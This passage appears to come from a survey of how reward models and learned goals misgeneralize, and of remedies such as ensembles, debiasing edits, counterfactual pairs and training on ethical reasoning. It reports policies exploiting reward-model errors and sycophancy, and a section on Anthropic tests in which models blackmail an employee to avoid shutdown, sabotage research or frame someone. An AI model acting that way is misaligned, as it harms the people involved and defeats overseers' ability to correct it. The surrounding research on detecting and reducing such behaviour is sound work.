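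HappyFaces is simpler than it looks because it requires only two of the rules that fit its labels, one based on the expression and one based on the word. These two features give four kinds of picture, and two kinds are unlabelled, so four rules fit. A picture could count as "happy" if the expression is happy, if the word is, if both are, or if at least one is. A commenter on the post similarly argued that a system prepared for every way a concept might splinter would need more than two classifiers.

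The next test was CoinRun, the game in which an agent learned to run to the right instead of fetching the coin. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023), in *CoinRun*, first trained an agent on levels with the coin at the right-hand end. It then explored 50 levels with the coin in random places, without rewards. From the recorded images, their algorithm ACE produced two candidate reward functions, one for reaching the coin and one for reaching the right-hand end. A person could choose between them by looking at one typical high-scoring image for each. The agent then trained on the chosen function.

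| Agent | Levels in which it got the coin |
| --- | --- |
| Moves right, with random jumps | 55.5% |
| Standard training | 59.1% |
| ACE, pursuing the average of both candidate rewards | 65.4% |
| ACE, after one answer from a person | 71.7% |

The standard agent's 59.1% is unimpressive compared with the score of an agent that simply moves right and picks up the coin if it is on the way. Without any human answer, ACE scored about 6.3 percentage points more than the standard agent, and the person's single answer added about 6.3 more. With that answer, the agent would turn back for a coin it had passed, but it still missed the coin in 28% of levels. The paper gives no score for an agent trained with the true reward on the new levels, so it is unclear how many of the misses came from a faulty goal and how many from clumsy play.

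Armstrong and colleagues hoped that the method could become a full solution to goal misgeneralization and that later versions would choose between the candidates without human help. But ACE is proprietary, and the 2023 paper describes what it produces without explaining how. Outside researchers can therefore use the HappyFaces test, but they cannot use the paper to check or build on the algorithm. The programme's promising results are limited to one image benchmark and one simple game.

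### Ensembles of reward models

A simpler idea for chatbots is to train several reward models on the same comparisons and treat disagreement between them as a warning. Developers can also train the policy on the models' average or lowest score, so that one model's error matters less.

*Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein et al., 2023) found that reward models that performed about equally well on held-out comparisons could give very different scores to the answers of a policy trained on one of them. Ensembles of reward models made policies less able to exploit reward errors, and they worked better when their members came from separate pretraining runs than when only the fine-tuning differed. But policies still exploited some errors because all the members made similar ones.

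Shared errors are so harmful because combining several models' scores doesn't remove them. Suppose five reward models all overrate a strange answer by 5 points because they use the same shortcut, and each also has its own random error with a standard deviation of 1 point. The average of the five scores is still about 5 points too high. The lowest score is typically about 1.2 points below the average, so even that score is about 3.8 points too high. The scores also differ no more than they would for an ordinary answer, so their spread doesn't reveal the error.

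Shared shortcuts are likely because separately trained networks tend to rely on the same easy features, as both networks in the ordinary Waterbirds ensemble did. Diversify and Disambiguate avoided this on Waterbirds, but forcing the members to differ has proved harder on large, varied data sets. *Scalable Ensemble Diversification for OOD Generalization and Detection* (Rubinstein, Scimeca and colleagues, 2024) trained ensembles of five classifiers on ImageNet, which has over a million photographs in 1,000 classes. On slightly corrupted images, the five members of an ordinary ensemble gave an average of 1.09 different answers per image, where 1 means complete agreement. Diversify and Disambiguate averaged 1.04, as did a similar method. The researchers retrained only the last two layers of each network, which may have left little room for differences.

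Rubinstein and colleagues' own method encourages disagreement on difficult training images and needs no second collection of images. Its count of disagreements reached the maximum of 5.00, but it did so on ordinary test images too, so a system that asked a person whenever its members disagreed would ask about everything. They therefore use a graded measure, which averaged 3.98 for ordinary images and 4.16 for slightly corrupted ones. That difference helped them detect unusual images, which the count alone would not have done.

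### Robots that ask about neglected features

Two robot studies from 2026 look for ambiguity in the examples themselves. In *Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026), people teach a robot arm to carry a cup of coffee across a table, keeping it upright, low, and away from a laptop and a person. A teacher who concentrates on the cup may pass the laptop at varying distances. The robot can't tell from this whether the distance doesn't matter or the teacher neglected it.

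The robot measures how much each feature varies between demonstrations. It compares that variation with simulations in which a demonstrator either cares about the feature or ignores it, then picks the set of neglected features that best explains the data. It tells the teacher which features these are and asks for new demonstrations that take them into account. When it learns from the combined data, it weights each set of demonstrations more heavily for the features the teacher was attending to.

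A language model, GPT-5.2, first removes features that people would consider irrelevant to the task, such as the distance to an apple. This is a practical answer to Soares's question about wind, because the language model can already roughly predict what people care about. The list also has to be short because the robot compares every possible set of neglected features, which means 16 sets for four features but more than a million for twenty.

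In simulation, each robot started with 10 demonstrations and received up to five more. Robots that asked about the neglected features learned the true reward faster than robots that asked about random ones, though the paper plots this advantage without giving a single figure for it. The benefit was least visible for height above the table, because demonstrations that did well on the other three features tended to do well on height too.

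The researchers also tested twelve people, who gave further demonstrations after hearing which feature the robot was unsure about, after watching the robot attempt the task, or with no guidance. On a scale where 1 is the gap between the best and worst available movements, naming the feature raised the reward by 0.021. Watching the robot lowered it by 0.016, and no guidance lowered it by 0.018. But when the researchers gave the demonstrations the same special weighting in all three conditions, the differences were no longer statistically significant. Much of the gain therefore came from the robot having information about what the teacher was attending to. The researchers always named the correct feature, so they did not test whether the robot could find it.

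*Asking Smarter Questions* (2026), a follow-up by the same researchers, replaces new demonstrations with comparisons. The robot keeps its confident estimates for the features its teacher showed well, assumes that irrelevant features have almost no weight, and starts with no assumption about the weights of the neglected ones. It then chooses the pair of movements whose comparison should reduce its uncertainty most. Most of that uncertainty concerns the neglected features, so most of the questions are about them.

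Across 20 simulated set-ups, this robot did on average 13.0% better than standard active learning after five questions and 11.3% better after ten. The largest gain was 30.8%, after four questions. The gain over random questions would be larger if standard active learning is better than random, but the paper shows the random baseline only in graphs. With 12 new participants, the better starting beliefs and an explanation of what the robot was unsure about each improved the result, and they worked best together. Participants rated the physical demand of comparisons at 3.8 out of 100, while a separate group had rated physical demonstrations at 31.7.

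Explanations can also narrow people's attention too much. In simulations with one neglected feature, performance rose over the first few questions and then fell. The simulated person based its answers only on the neglected feature, so the robot learned a lot about that feature's direction and nothing about how to balance it against the others. One participant in the user study similarly wasn't sure how much to prioritise the named feature.

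Both studies start from a list of features that includes the important ones. They also treat high variation as the sign of a gap, which would miss the ambiguity in Yudkowsky and Soares's argument. If every good example is a thriving, smiling person, smiling does not vary, so this method would infer that the teachers had taken great care over it.

### When nobody can answer

Asking a person helps only if that person can judge the case. If someone has put a photograph of the diamond in front of the camera, a person watching the feed will confirm that the diamond is safe, even if the diamond is gone. Raters may also disagree, and some decisions have to be made before an answer arrives. The system then has to act while several rules still fit the labelled examples.

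The ACE agent that asked nobody pursued the average of its two candidate rewards. This worked in CoinRun because the goals hardly compete: an agent can get the coin and then continue to the right. It works badly when the goals compete for resources. In the earlier example, an agent has 1,000 units of resources, a flourishing person requires 10 and a smiling machine requires 0.01. If the agent cannot tell whether smiling machines count, averaging the two rules gives 100 points to a world of people and 50,000 to a world of smiling machines, so it would spend all its resources on the machines.

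Other ways to combine the rules protect them better. If the system maximises the sum of the logarithms of the two scores, a score of zero under either rule is infinitely bad. The best plan is then about 50 people and 50,000 machines, which wastes half of the resources but avoids the worst outcome. If the system instead maximises the lower of the two scores, it chooses 100 people. But that result depends on the units. If the learned rule's scores were a thousand times smaller, it would choose about 50 people. Labels often do not determine how the two scales compare.

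A different approach is to avoid strange cases. Taylor and colleagues call this the problem of conservative concepts. Suppose a system is trained on examples of 10,000 screwdrivers and 10,000 other objects, then has to make a screwdriver. The simplest rule that separates the two groups may also admit extremely tiny screwdrivers, which are cheap to make. The narrowest rule admits only the 10,000 originals, which the system cannot copy exactly. People want something in between, a fairly average screwdriver, but nobody has defined that precisely.

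Taylor and colleagues suggest one candidate, counting only cases that are unambiguously positive. In the three-feature example, a thriving, smiling person is the only case that all 64 rules classify as good. A system limited to such cases would never build smiling machines, but it would also do nothing for those the examples left out, such as contented people who aren't smiling and thriving artificial minds. It would still need rules that classify unusual cases differently, which an ensemble does not provide if its members all rely on the same shortcut.

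A system can also optimize less aggressively. A quantilizer, which Taylor proposed in 2015, picks at random from, say, the top 1% of actions in a starting distribution instead of taking the best one. No action becomes more than 100 times as likely as it was in that distribution, so the average error can grow by at most a factor of 100. It is hard to find a distribution in which a random action is safe and the top 1% are good enough to do the job.

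Doing nothing is not always a safe fallback. In Yudkowsky's example of the patient on life support, leaving the equipment running is also a decision, and a system whose rules conflict about the patient has no option that satisfies all of them.

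## Can incidental features be removed?

A developer who knows that a reward model favours long answers can try to remove that preference directly. Most remedies of this type target a feature identified in advance, such as length, confidence or agreement with the user. They change the training data, the training process or the finished model.

### Changing the data

The simplest remedy is to balance the training set. Suppose people preferred the longer answer in 7,000 of 10,000 comparisons. A developer can keep 3,000 of those 7,000, along with the 3,000 in which people preferred the shorter answer, so that length alone no longer predicts the label.

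Balancing discards 4,000 comparisons and can also create a bias against long answers. If longer answers are more accurate on average, they should win more than half the time. In the balanced set they win exactly half, and a reward model that rewards accuracy can only fit this by penalising length. Fein and colleagues tested newer models whose developers had curated the data against long answers, and this effect may partly explain why those models marked down long correct ones.

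Counterfactual pairs avoid this problem. They are pairs of answers that differ in one feature and, as far as possible, in nothing else. In the earlier example of accuracy and confidence, the better answer in each training pair was a point ahead on both, so a reward model could fit the data equally well with weights of 2 and 0, 1 and 1, or 0 and 2. Now add pairs of equally accurate answers, one of them a point more confident, and label each pair a tie. If the model gives the confident answer a probability p of winning, the loss for a tie is

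−½ ln p − ½ ln(1 − p),

which is lowest at p = 50%. The loss is 0.69 if the weight on confidence is 0, 0.81 if it is 1, and 1.13 if it is 2. Only the weights 2 and 0 now fit all the data. In principle one such pair would settle the matter, but training averages the loss over all examples, so a few ties among thousands of ordinary pairs would change the weights very slowly.

Real answers are harder to edit than toy ones because a rewrite that makes an answer more accurate may also make it longer, and the reward model could then learn to favour length. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) therefore combines two kinds of pair. In the first, the answers differ mainly in one quality that should matter, such as accuracy, and the better one is labelled as preferred. For the second, the researchers place two existing answers under a question that neither addresses. Both answers are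 now useless, so the pair is labelled a tie, even if one has many more bullet points. The reward model can then learn to reward bullet points only when the content is relevant.

Tianqi Liu and colleagues published a related procedure called RRM in 2025. It pairs each question with answers written for other questions and labels the pairs by a rule under which the off-topic answer loses. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) point out that RRM's guarantee of removing incidental features depends on this rule and on an assumption about which features cause which.

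The measured gains are moderate. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) found that preference models chose the more structured of two answers 89.5% of the time and disagreed with people in more than half of the cases that tested vagueness or jargon. Further training on counterfactual pairs lowered the average disagreement by 6.9 percentage points. Liu and colleagues compared their method, BiasReducer, with two data-based methods. Averaged over five reward models, a version of RRM raised accuracy on the hard part of RM-Bench from 52.5% to 56.8%, and training on pairs that differed in a chosen feature raised it to 54.5%.

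### Changing the training

Other methods change how the reward model learns from the comparisons, rather than the comparisons themselves. ODIN splits the score into a part for quality and a part for length, but it works only for features that someone has listed. Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) tried to avoid needing a list in *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF*. Their model, CausalRM, divides its internal representation of an answer into a "causal" part, which should contain what people care about, and a "non-causal" part for everything else.

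A language model first turns the question and answer into a list of numbers, h. An encoder then maps h to two shorter lists, c for the causal part and n for the non-causal part. Three further components use these lists:

1. A reward head computes the score from c alone.
2. A decoder tries to reconstruct h from c and n together, so that the encoder cannot simply discard information.
3. An adversary tries to predict the human choice from n.

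The adversary's weights change in the direction that improves its predictions. Before the same signal reaches the encoder, the program reverses its sign, so the encoder changes in the direction that makes the adversary's predictions worse. Researchers call this gradient reversal. The encoder and the other parts minimise

L(choice) + λ₁K(c) + λ₂L(reconstruction) + λ₃K(n) − λ₄L(adversary).

L(choice) is the usual Bradley–Terry loss, and L(adversary) is the same loss computed from the adversary's scores. K(c) and K(n) penalise the amount of information in each part, which should help limit c to the information needed to compute the score. The developers choose the four λ values.

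Yang and colleagues trained CausalRM on maths solutions and on the dialogues in HH-RLHF. On held-out pairs, its accuracy was 70.1% in maths and 72.3% in dialogue, compared with 67.9% and 70.6% for a standard reward model. On data sets from other sources, CausalRM scored 85.6% in maths and 62.3% in dialogue, and the standard model scored 83.0% and 59.7%. The policy trained on CausalRM solved 74.0% of the held-out maths problems, compared with 67.8% for the policy trained on the standard model. A third reward model, InfoRM, was only 1.8 points less accurate than the standard one, but its policy solved 48.0% of the problems, fewer than before reinforcement learning.

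To test for shortcuts, the researchers added "Sure, here is the response:" to 80% of the preferred answers in the training data and 20% of the rejected ones. In the test data, the phrase was equally common in both. The standard model's accuracy was 11.4 points lower than when it was trained on clean data, and CausalRM's was 1.7 points lower. CausalRM's scores in maths also hardly varied with answer length.

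These results are good, but it is not obvious why the method should produce them. Nothing in the formula identifies a feature as incidental. If length predicts people's choices in the training data, L(choice) trains the encoder to keep length in c, and the adversary trains it to remove length from n. The formula therefore separates features that predict the label from features that don't, and would count an incidental feature as causal if it always accompanied the intended one. The penalty on information may help in practice, perhaps because it favours the features that predict best. The evidence that CausalRM ignores incidental features covers only the two that the researchers tested.

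### Editing the finished model

Retraining is expensive, so several groups edit a reward model that already exists. Fein and colleagues rely on the observation that networks often represent a concept as a direction. An answer's internal representation is a point in a space with thousands of dimensions, and making the answer longer tends to move the point roughly the same way. Their method for length has four steps:

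1. Collect correct answers to maths problems in a concise and a padded version.
2. Run each through the reward model and record h, the numbers in the last layer just before the score.
3. Subtract the average h of the concise answers from the average h of the padded ones, and scale the result to length 1. Call this direction p.
4. For every new answer, replace h by h − α(p·h)p before computing the score.

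The product p·h measures how far the answer lies along the length direction. Setting α = 1, which is called null-space projection, removes that component completely and leaves everything at right angles to it unchanged.

For example, suppose h has two coordinates, one for correctness and one for length, and the reward model gives them weights of 2 and 1. If p points exactly along the length coordinate, the projection leaves weights of 2 and 0, as intended. Now suppose the second coordinate is instead agreement with the user, and agreeing answers in the probe data also tended to be correct, so that p = (0.6, 0.8). The projection then leaves weights of 0.8 and −0.6. The weight on correctness has fallen by more than half, and the model now penalises agreement.

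The projection mostly reduced the influence of length, expressions of uncertainty and an answer's position among the options. In DeBERTa, the oldest of the five models, the correlation between length and reward on a broad benchmark fell from 0.61 to 0.07. In the newer Skywork-Llama-8B, which had been penalising length, it rose slightly, from 0.27 to 0.31. The edited models preferred hedged answers more often when the answer was wrong, and still preferred direct answers when they had ranked the options correctly. The variation with position shrank significantly in three of the five models. Average accuracy on the benchmark was 70.1% before editing and stayed between 69.3% and 70.1% afterwards.

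The edit can do harm if it is too strong. In one test, the researchers added a low, medium or high confidence rating to each correct answer. They then measured the correlation between the rating a model preferred and whether that model had ranked the correct answer first. The full projection raised this correlation from 0.18 to 0.39 for Skywork-Qwen-8B. For Skywork-Llama-8B, it lowered the correlation from 0.35 to 0.13, because the direction it removed also contained useful information about how likely the answer was to be right. At half strength, the correlation for that model stayed at 0.35.

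For sycophancy, the projection could not reduce agreement with users' wrong suggestions without also reducing agreement with their correct ones or causing some other loss, much as in the example with the tilted direction. Fein and colleagues also doubt that removing a single direction could eliminate the reward models' preference for the style of particular language models, because that style is mixed up with content and depends on the prompt.

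Other edits have similar limits. Shinoda and colleagues found the neurons whose activity tracked five features of style, including length and bold text, and replaced their activity with its median. This raised the accuracy of the reward model FsfairX only from 77.9% to 78.0% on pairs where the better answer was not longer, and lowered it from 75.6% to 74.9% on pairs where the better answer did not have more paragraphs. An older method, which estimates how reward depends on length and subtracts the estimate, had a far larger effect on the same model. Accuracy rose from 49.8% to 80.1% where the worse answer had the more elaborate style, but fell from 88.4% to 59.6% where the better answer had it. Overall accuracy stayed at 71.3%, so the correction had mainly reversed the bias.

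Liu and colleagues choose edits for each new data set. BiasReducer learns one direction for each feature on a fixed list, then measures which of these features affects the scores most on the new answers, without using preference labels. On real users' votes where style and preference conflicted, it raised the average accuracy of five reward models by 18.0 percentage points, from about 33% to about 51%. This gain was larger than that of either data-based method, but the resulting accuracy was roughly what guessing would achieve on these difficult pairs.

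### When the pressure moves to another feature

Successfully correcting one feature can still make the trained policy worse. Lamparth and colleagues call this reward bias substitution and demonstrated it with a length penalty. They trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small language model, on the scores of Skywork-Llama-8B, subtracting λ points for every 100 tokens in an answer. They did four training runs each for λ = 0, 4 and 8.

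| Measure | No penalty (λ = 0) | Strong penalty (λ = 8) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average length in tokens | 204 | 170 |
| Average confidence the model stated | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| How well confidence separated right from wrong answers (0.5 = not at all, 1 = perfectly) | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Accuracy on trivia questions, answered freely | 56% | 41% |

The penalty shortened the answers as intended, but it also made the model more confident and reduced its accuracy on trivia questions. Accuracy on a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge did not change, so a developer who checked only length and that test would have considered the correction a success. Training without the penalty left confidence and trivia accuracy unchanged, so reinforcement learning alone was not the cause. A likely explanation is that the penalty discouraged hedges because they take up words. Reward models already tend to favour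 answers without hedges.

This can happen even if the reward model's weight on confidence never changes. Suppose people care only about accuracy, but the reward model adds up length, confidence and accuracy with a weight of 1 each. Each feature is measured in standard deviations from its average and follows a bell curve in the original chatbot's answers. Longer answers tend to be less confident (correlation −0.5) and more accurate (correlation 0.4). Confidence and accuracy are unrelated.

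When features follow bell curves, the earlier formula gives the increase in a feature's average under the best possible policy. The increase is the feature's own weight, plus each other feature's weight times its correlation with this one, all divided by β. With β = 1, confidence rises by 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, where the −0.5 comes from length. If the developer removes length from the score, confidence rises by 1 instead.

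| Change from the original chatbot | Length | Confidence | Accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reward model with all three weights | +0.9 | +0.5 | +1.4 |
| After removing the weight on length | −0.1 | +1.0 | +1.0 |

Rewarding length had lowered confidence, because longer answers contained more hedges, and raised accuracy, because longer answers were more often right. Removing that reward therefore made answers more confident and less accurate. In general, removing a weight a from length changes the average confidence by −ρa/β, where ρ is the correlation between length and confidence and β is the strength of the penalty for drifting from the original model. The change is zero only if the two features are uncorrelated, and a weaker penalty makes it larger.

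A length penalty could also encourage sycophancy, although it did not significantly do so in the experiment with Llama. Lamparth and colleagues examined 14,375 answers from eight language models to posts on a Reddit forum about personal conflicts. In every case, users had judged the writer of the post to be at fault. Answers that took the writer's side were about 125 characters shorter than the others, after adjusting for the model and the post, so penalizing length could favour them.

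### Why a fixed test set is not enough

Developers usually check a correction on an audit set, a fixed collection of answers with known verdicts. Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score computed on such a set can reliably show whether the correction worked. They distinguish several outcomes by what happens to the policy after training. In a success, the true reward rises and no other incidental feature moves. In a contaminated success, it rises but another incidental feature also moves. In a substitution, another incidental feature moves and the true reward does not rise. In an overcorrection, the true reward falls although no other incidental feature moves.

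The theorem states that there are four starting policies that lead to these four outcomes even though the audit set, the reward model before and after the correction, the true reward and β are all the same. Any score on the audit set, such as accuracy, win rate or correlation with length, is therefore the same too. The audit set can't show which outcome will occur, even if the true reward of every answer in it is known.

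The toy example can produce all four if we leave the two reward models as they were and change only how the features correlate in the original chatbot's answers.

| Correlation of length with confidence | Correlation of length with accuracy | Change in confidence after the correction | Change in accuracy after the correction | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | −0.4 | 0 | +0.4 | Success |
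| −0.5 | −0.4 | +0.5 | +0.4 | Contaminated success |
| −0.5 | +0.4 | +0.5 | −0.4 | Substitution |
| 0 | +0.4 | 0 | −0.4 | Overcorrection |

The audit set contains no information about the starting chatbot, so it can't show which row applies. The theorem proves only that such cases exist, so audit scores may still be a useful guide on average. The theorem also assumes that the audit answers do not come from the chatbot the developer is about to train, which is true of the standard public benchmarks. There is some sign that the problem occurs in practice. Lamparth and colleagues cite a 2024 comparison by Ivison and colleagues in which the reward model with the highest RewardBench score trained the weakest policy.

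They also tested the older length correction that subtracts an estimate of length's effect. Across a set of varied instructions, it lowered the average correlation between reward and length in five reward models from 0.32 to 0.04. But that figure pools answers to different questions, while a policy chooses between answers to the same question. Within a single question, the four newer models penalised length after the correction, and in three of them the correlation was further from zero than before. When the researchers used one corrected model to pick the best of several answers to maths problems, accuracy fell by 3.6 points.

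Lamparth and colleagues then surveyed 30 published works on correcting reward models and similar preference-learning methods. None reported enough evidence to establish success. In five, the true reward fell in at least one setting. One of these five is a paper by Fein and colleagues, which Lamparth co-wrote, though its projection method still improved results for four of the five reward models in the new test. Another twelve measured the trained policy or the answers it would select and found an improvement, but did not report what happened to a stated list of other incidental features. The remaining thirteen did not measure the effect on true reward at that stage. None of the 30 checked whether the resulting policy had become more confident, although confidence was the feature that changed in the Llama experiment.

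### Testing what the trained policy produces

Lamparth and colleagues also prove that a developer can tell all four outcomes apart by training one policy on the original reward model and another on the corrected model, then comparing the policies' average true reward and their average for every incidental feature on a list. The proof is short because these quantities define the outcomes. The measurements are difficult to get because nobody can directly observe the true reward of an open-ended answer, so the researchers used accuracy on trivia questions as a substitute.

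One recommendation is to run the corrected reward model with at least two starting chatbots from different model families and track at least the length, confidence and sycophancy of their answers. A short training run is enough, or a developer can have each chatbot write many answers and use the reward model to pick the best.

They also ask developers to report the spread of the scores before and after the correction. Doubling every score has the same effect on the best policy as halving β, so a correction that changes the spread can change the policy's behaviour even if it doesn't change how any pair is ranked.

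A developer who follows this advice can rule out substitution only among the features on the list. An average can also stay the same when a policy's behaviour changes, for example if the policy becomes overconfident on half the questions and too hesitant on the other half.

### Searching for features nobody has named

Somebody has to think of a feature before it can go on such a list, and Soares expected people to fail at this. Several recent methods try to automate that step.

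Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026), in *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases*, had a language model propose possible biases of a reward model in plain words and refine them over several rounds. The method recovered known biases and found new ones. Skywork-V2-8B, a leading open reward model, often wrongly favoured answers with redundant spacing or made-up content. Few developers would have listed spacing as a possible bias. Repeatedly improving the best proposals appeared to work better than generating many at once and keeping the best.

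*UNMASK* (2026) searches the preference data instead of questioning a model. On RewardBench2, it found length and formatting effects without being told to look for them. In the part of the benchmark that tests whether answers stay on topic, nine of the ten strongest features concerned this kind of structure rather than particular words. In the part that tests precise instruction-following, none of the 95 candidate features was statistically significant. The data there may contain no shortcut, or one that the program cannot describe.

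A third approach is to examine the reward model's internal activity. *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (2025) splits that activity into tens of thousands of features, has GPT-4o describe them, and sorts them by whether they accompany the answers people prefer. One feature in the preferred group responds to structured, analytical text about calculation or programming. The sorting cannot show whether people liked the analysis or the structure, so a person still has to decide which features are incidental.

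*RewardExplainer* (2026) applies a stricter filter. It generates explanations for a reward model's choices in 50 pairs of answers and keeps an explanation as a possible bias only if it passes two tests. The model's choice must differ from the human verdict on that pair, and editing the answers in both directions must change the scores as the explanation predicts. The second test excludes explanations that merely sound plausible. Because of the first, the method depends on the data already containing pairs where the model's choice differs from the human verdict. In the example of thriving people and rubble, the choices of a reward model that tracks smiles match every label, so this filter would find no bias in it.

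A search has to produce new cases, such as the smiling machine, to find that error. *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself* (Pathmanathan and Huang, 2026) moves towards this by using a reward model to search for answers that the model itself scores wrongly, with no list of features and little new labelling. But a search guided by a reward model also needs some way other than the model's own score to recognise that a high-scoring answer is bad.

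## Does it help to teach the reasons behind the labels?

Most of the remedies so far are ways to work out, after people have labelled the cases, which features the labels should depend on. Those people often know this already. Instead of labelling a case just "good", they could write "good, because this person's life is going well", and a learner that understood the sentence would not have to guess whether the smile mattered.

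A reason can also give much more information than a verdict. A yes-or-no label gives at most one bit on average, enough to halve the number of remaining rules. A sentence that picks one feature out of 1,000 gives about ten bits, as many as ten perfectly chosen labels. In the example of thriving people and rubble, the sentence "a case is good exactly if the individual fares well" would reduce the 64 remaining rules to one.

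### Anthropic's test of ethical reasoning

In 2025 Anthropic found that language models from several developers sometimes behaved badly in fictional dilemmas. In one, a model handling a company's email learns that an employee is about to shut it down, and can try to stop this by threatening to reveal the employee's affair. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic tried to train such behaviour out of Claude Sonnet 4. The model's misconduct rate averaged 22% over three tests, which covered blackmail, sabotage of research and framing someone for a crime.

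The researchers first had Claude generate scenarios much like the tests, each with a strong goal and an unethical way to reach it. They kept about 10,000 transcripts in which the AI did not choose the unethical option. Fine-tuning the model on these lowered the rate only to 15%.

One explanation is that the transcripts fit more than one rule. An AI may leave a rival's system alone because sabotage is wrong, or because it is busy with an urgent repair and never considers sabotage. These two rules can lead to different behaviour the next time the AI is tempted.

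The researchers then generated new transcripts with an extra instruction in the prompt, such as to oppose deception and leave final decisions to humans. They deleted the instruction before training, so the model saw only the responses. These discussed ethics and values more often. With the best instruction, the misconduct rate fell to about 3%.

In a third data set, the user faces the dilemma and the AI only gives advice. In one published example, the security architect of a power grid asks how far to relax a rule that requires human approval for large automatic defences. Claude declines to pick a number and asks what caused an earlier automated blackout. It then suggests automatic action for measures that are easy to reverse and human approval for riskier ones.

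| Training data | Tokens | Misconduct rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No extra training | 0 | 22% |
| Good conduct in test-like cases | about 30 million | 15% |
| The same with fuller ethical reasoning | about 30 million | about 3% |
| More of the same | about 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice on users' dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

The advice contains no scenes in which an AI faces temptation, so the model could not have learned from it merely to recognise the test. Training on the advice also led to better results than training on the test-like data on an older version of Anthropic's broad automated assessment. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic trained on test-like cases, almost never resorted to blackmail, but it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations far from its training.

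To produce the advice, Claude drafted a question posing a dilemma based on a section of the company's constitution, revised the question, wrote an answer, and then rewrote the answer with that section in view. Skipping the revision of the question raised the misconduct rate to 2%, which is within the margin of error, but skipping the rewrite of the answer raised it to 19%, so nearly all of the benefit depended on that rewrite.

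Kutasov and colleagues conclude that the reasons matter more than the actions. Their experiments support this but do not isolate the effect of the reasons. In a published transcript from the plain set, the AI already gives a short reason for refusing to sabotage a competitor, saying that it "would compromise my integrity". The comparison is therefore between brief and fuller reasoning. Rewriting an answer can also change its tone and recommendations.

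A small experiment by de la Fuente and Conmy (2026), in *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models*, gives another reason for caution. They fine-tuned a model with 4 billion parameters on maths answers that ended in a box, then asked it questions unrelated to maths. It boxed 10.3% of its answers. When every training answer also contained the sentence "I always put my final answer in" a box, the figure rose to 94.5%. But an irrelevant sentence, saying only that the question came from a larger set, raised it to 62.5%. Other filler sentences raised it less, the least effective to 21.5%. The researchers cannot explain this. Some of the benefit of adding a reason may therefore come from adding any sentence at all. A stated policy about boxes is also a very simple kind of reason.

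### Teaching the constitution through documents

Kutasov and colleagues suspect that a model falls back on what it learned in pretraining when its safety training does not cover a situation. Much of the pretraining text about AI is science fiction in which the AI behaves badly. In line with this, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often in one test when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude.

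They therefore trained models on web-style documents, such as blog posts and podcast transcripts about the constitution, along with stories about AI characters who behave well. The stories could give the reasons for a character's actions by narrating its thoughts. None of the documents targeted the blackmail test. Training on a large collection with many stories reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. In a separate experiment with a smaller type of model, the benefit lasted through reinforcement learning aimed at harmlessness.

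A model can learn to recite a constitution without acting on it. To check for this, the researchers compared many trained models and found that those that recalled the constitution better also gave better answers to open questions and blackmailed less. They infer that the models had absorbed some of the content. This inference is not very strong, because the models had trained on different amounts of text, and more text could improve recall and behaviour separately.

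The models also gave different answers when asked what Claude thinks and when asked what they themselves think, which suggests that adoption was incomplete. The gap remained in Claude Opus 4.5. Kutasov and colleagues say they do not know why documents work better than chats. They also note that their tests cover a limited set of failures and that their methods would not stop a model from learning to cheat if its training rewarded cheating.

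### Why OpenAI found so little effect

Two months earlier, OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* had reported a mostly negative result. Midtraining is a stage between pretraining and the later training that turns a model into an assistant. The researchers trained one copy of a model on 230,000 documents about AI systems that choose a good action, a second copy on the same number of documents about AI systems that choose a bad one, and a third copy on neither set. All three then received the same training in reasoning.

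On multiple-choice questions close to the documents, the copies ranked as expected. On most chat tests, the copies trained on good and bad examples scored about the same. On tests in which the model acts as an agent, none of the three was better on average.

These documents gave the AI's reasons for avoiding the alternative, so a lack of reasons cannot explain why the result differed from Anthropic's. But the two experiments differ in several other ways.

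| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Material | Documents about a whole constitution, in many formats, and stories about an AI's character | Accounts of an AI choosing between a good and a bad action in a safety scenario |
| Model | Versions of Claude Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5 | A model about the size of o4-mini |
| Later training | General chats and, in one experiment, reinforcement learning for harmlessness | Maths, coding and other reasoning tasks, with no safety training |

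*Alignment Pretraining* (2026) describes how its researchers made the documents that OpenAI used. They started from test questions and had cheap language models write several documents around each, which may be why the effect was clearest on those questions. The later training probably matters too. Anthropic then trained its models on some examples of good conduct, which the documents could help them interpret, while OpenAI left such examples out to measure the effect of the documents alone.

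The experiments also agree more than their conclusions suggest. Both included a blackmail test. OpenAI's copy trained on good examples did best on it, followed by the copy trained on bad examples and then the one trained on no documents. OpenAI suggests that training on any documents about AI safety may have made the subject more prominent in the model. Anthropic's main comparison was with models not trained on such documents, so part of the improvement it found could have the same cause.

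A later OpenAI experiment trained a model directly on conduct. In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) devoted 5% of the model's reinforcement learning to difficult conversations, each with written criteria for what a good response should do and avoid. The model beat an otherwise similar one on 44 of 53 separate tests. When all the added conversations were about health, the model still improved on 17 of 19 tests outside health. Good conduct can therefore spread widely in an OpenAI model. The experiment does not show that the written criteria caused this, because no model was trained on the same conversations with verdicts alone.

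### When examples contradict the reasons

In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) tested whether documents can determine which motive a model learns when its training examples fit more than one. In their invented world, an AI assigns crews to trading voyages. It can follow a charter, which favours crews that have had less work and never mentions cost, or it can choose the cheapest crew. The researchers trained models on documents about one of these motives, then on 8,192 examples in which both motives led to the same choice of crew.

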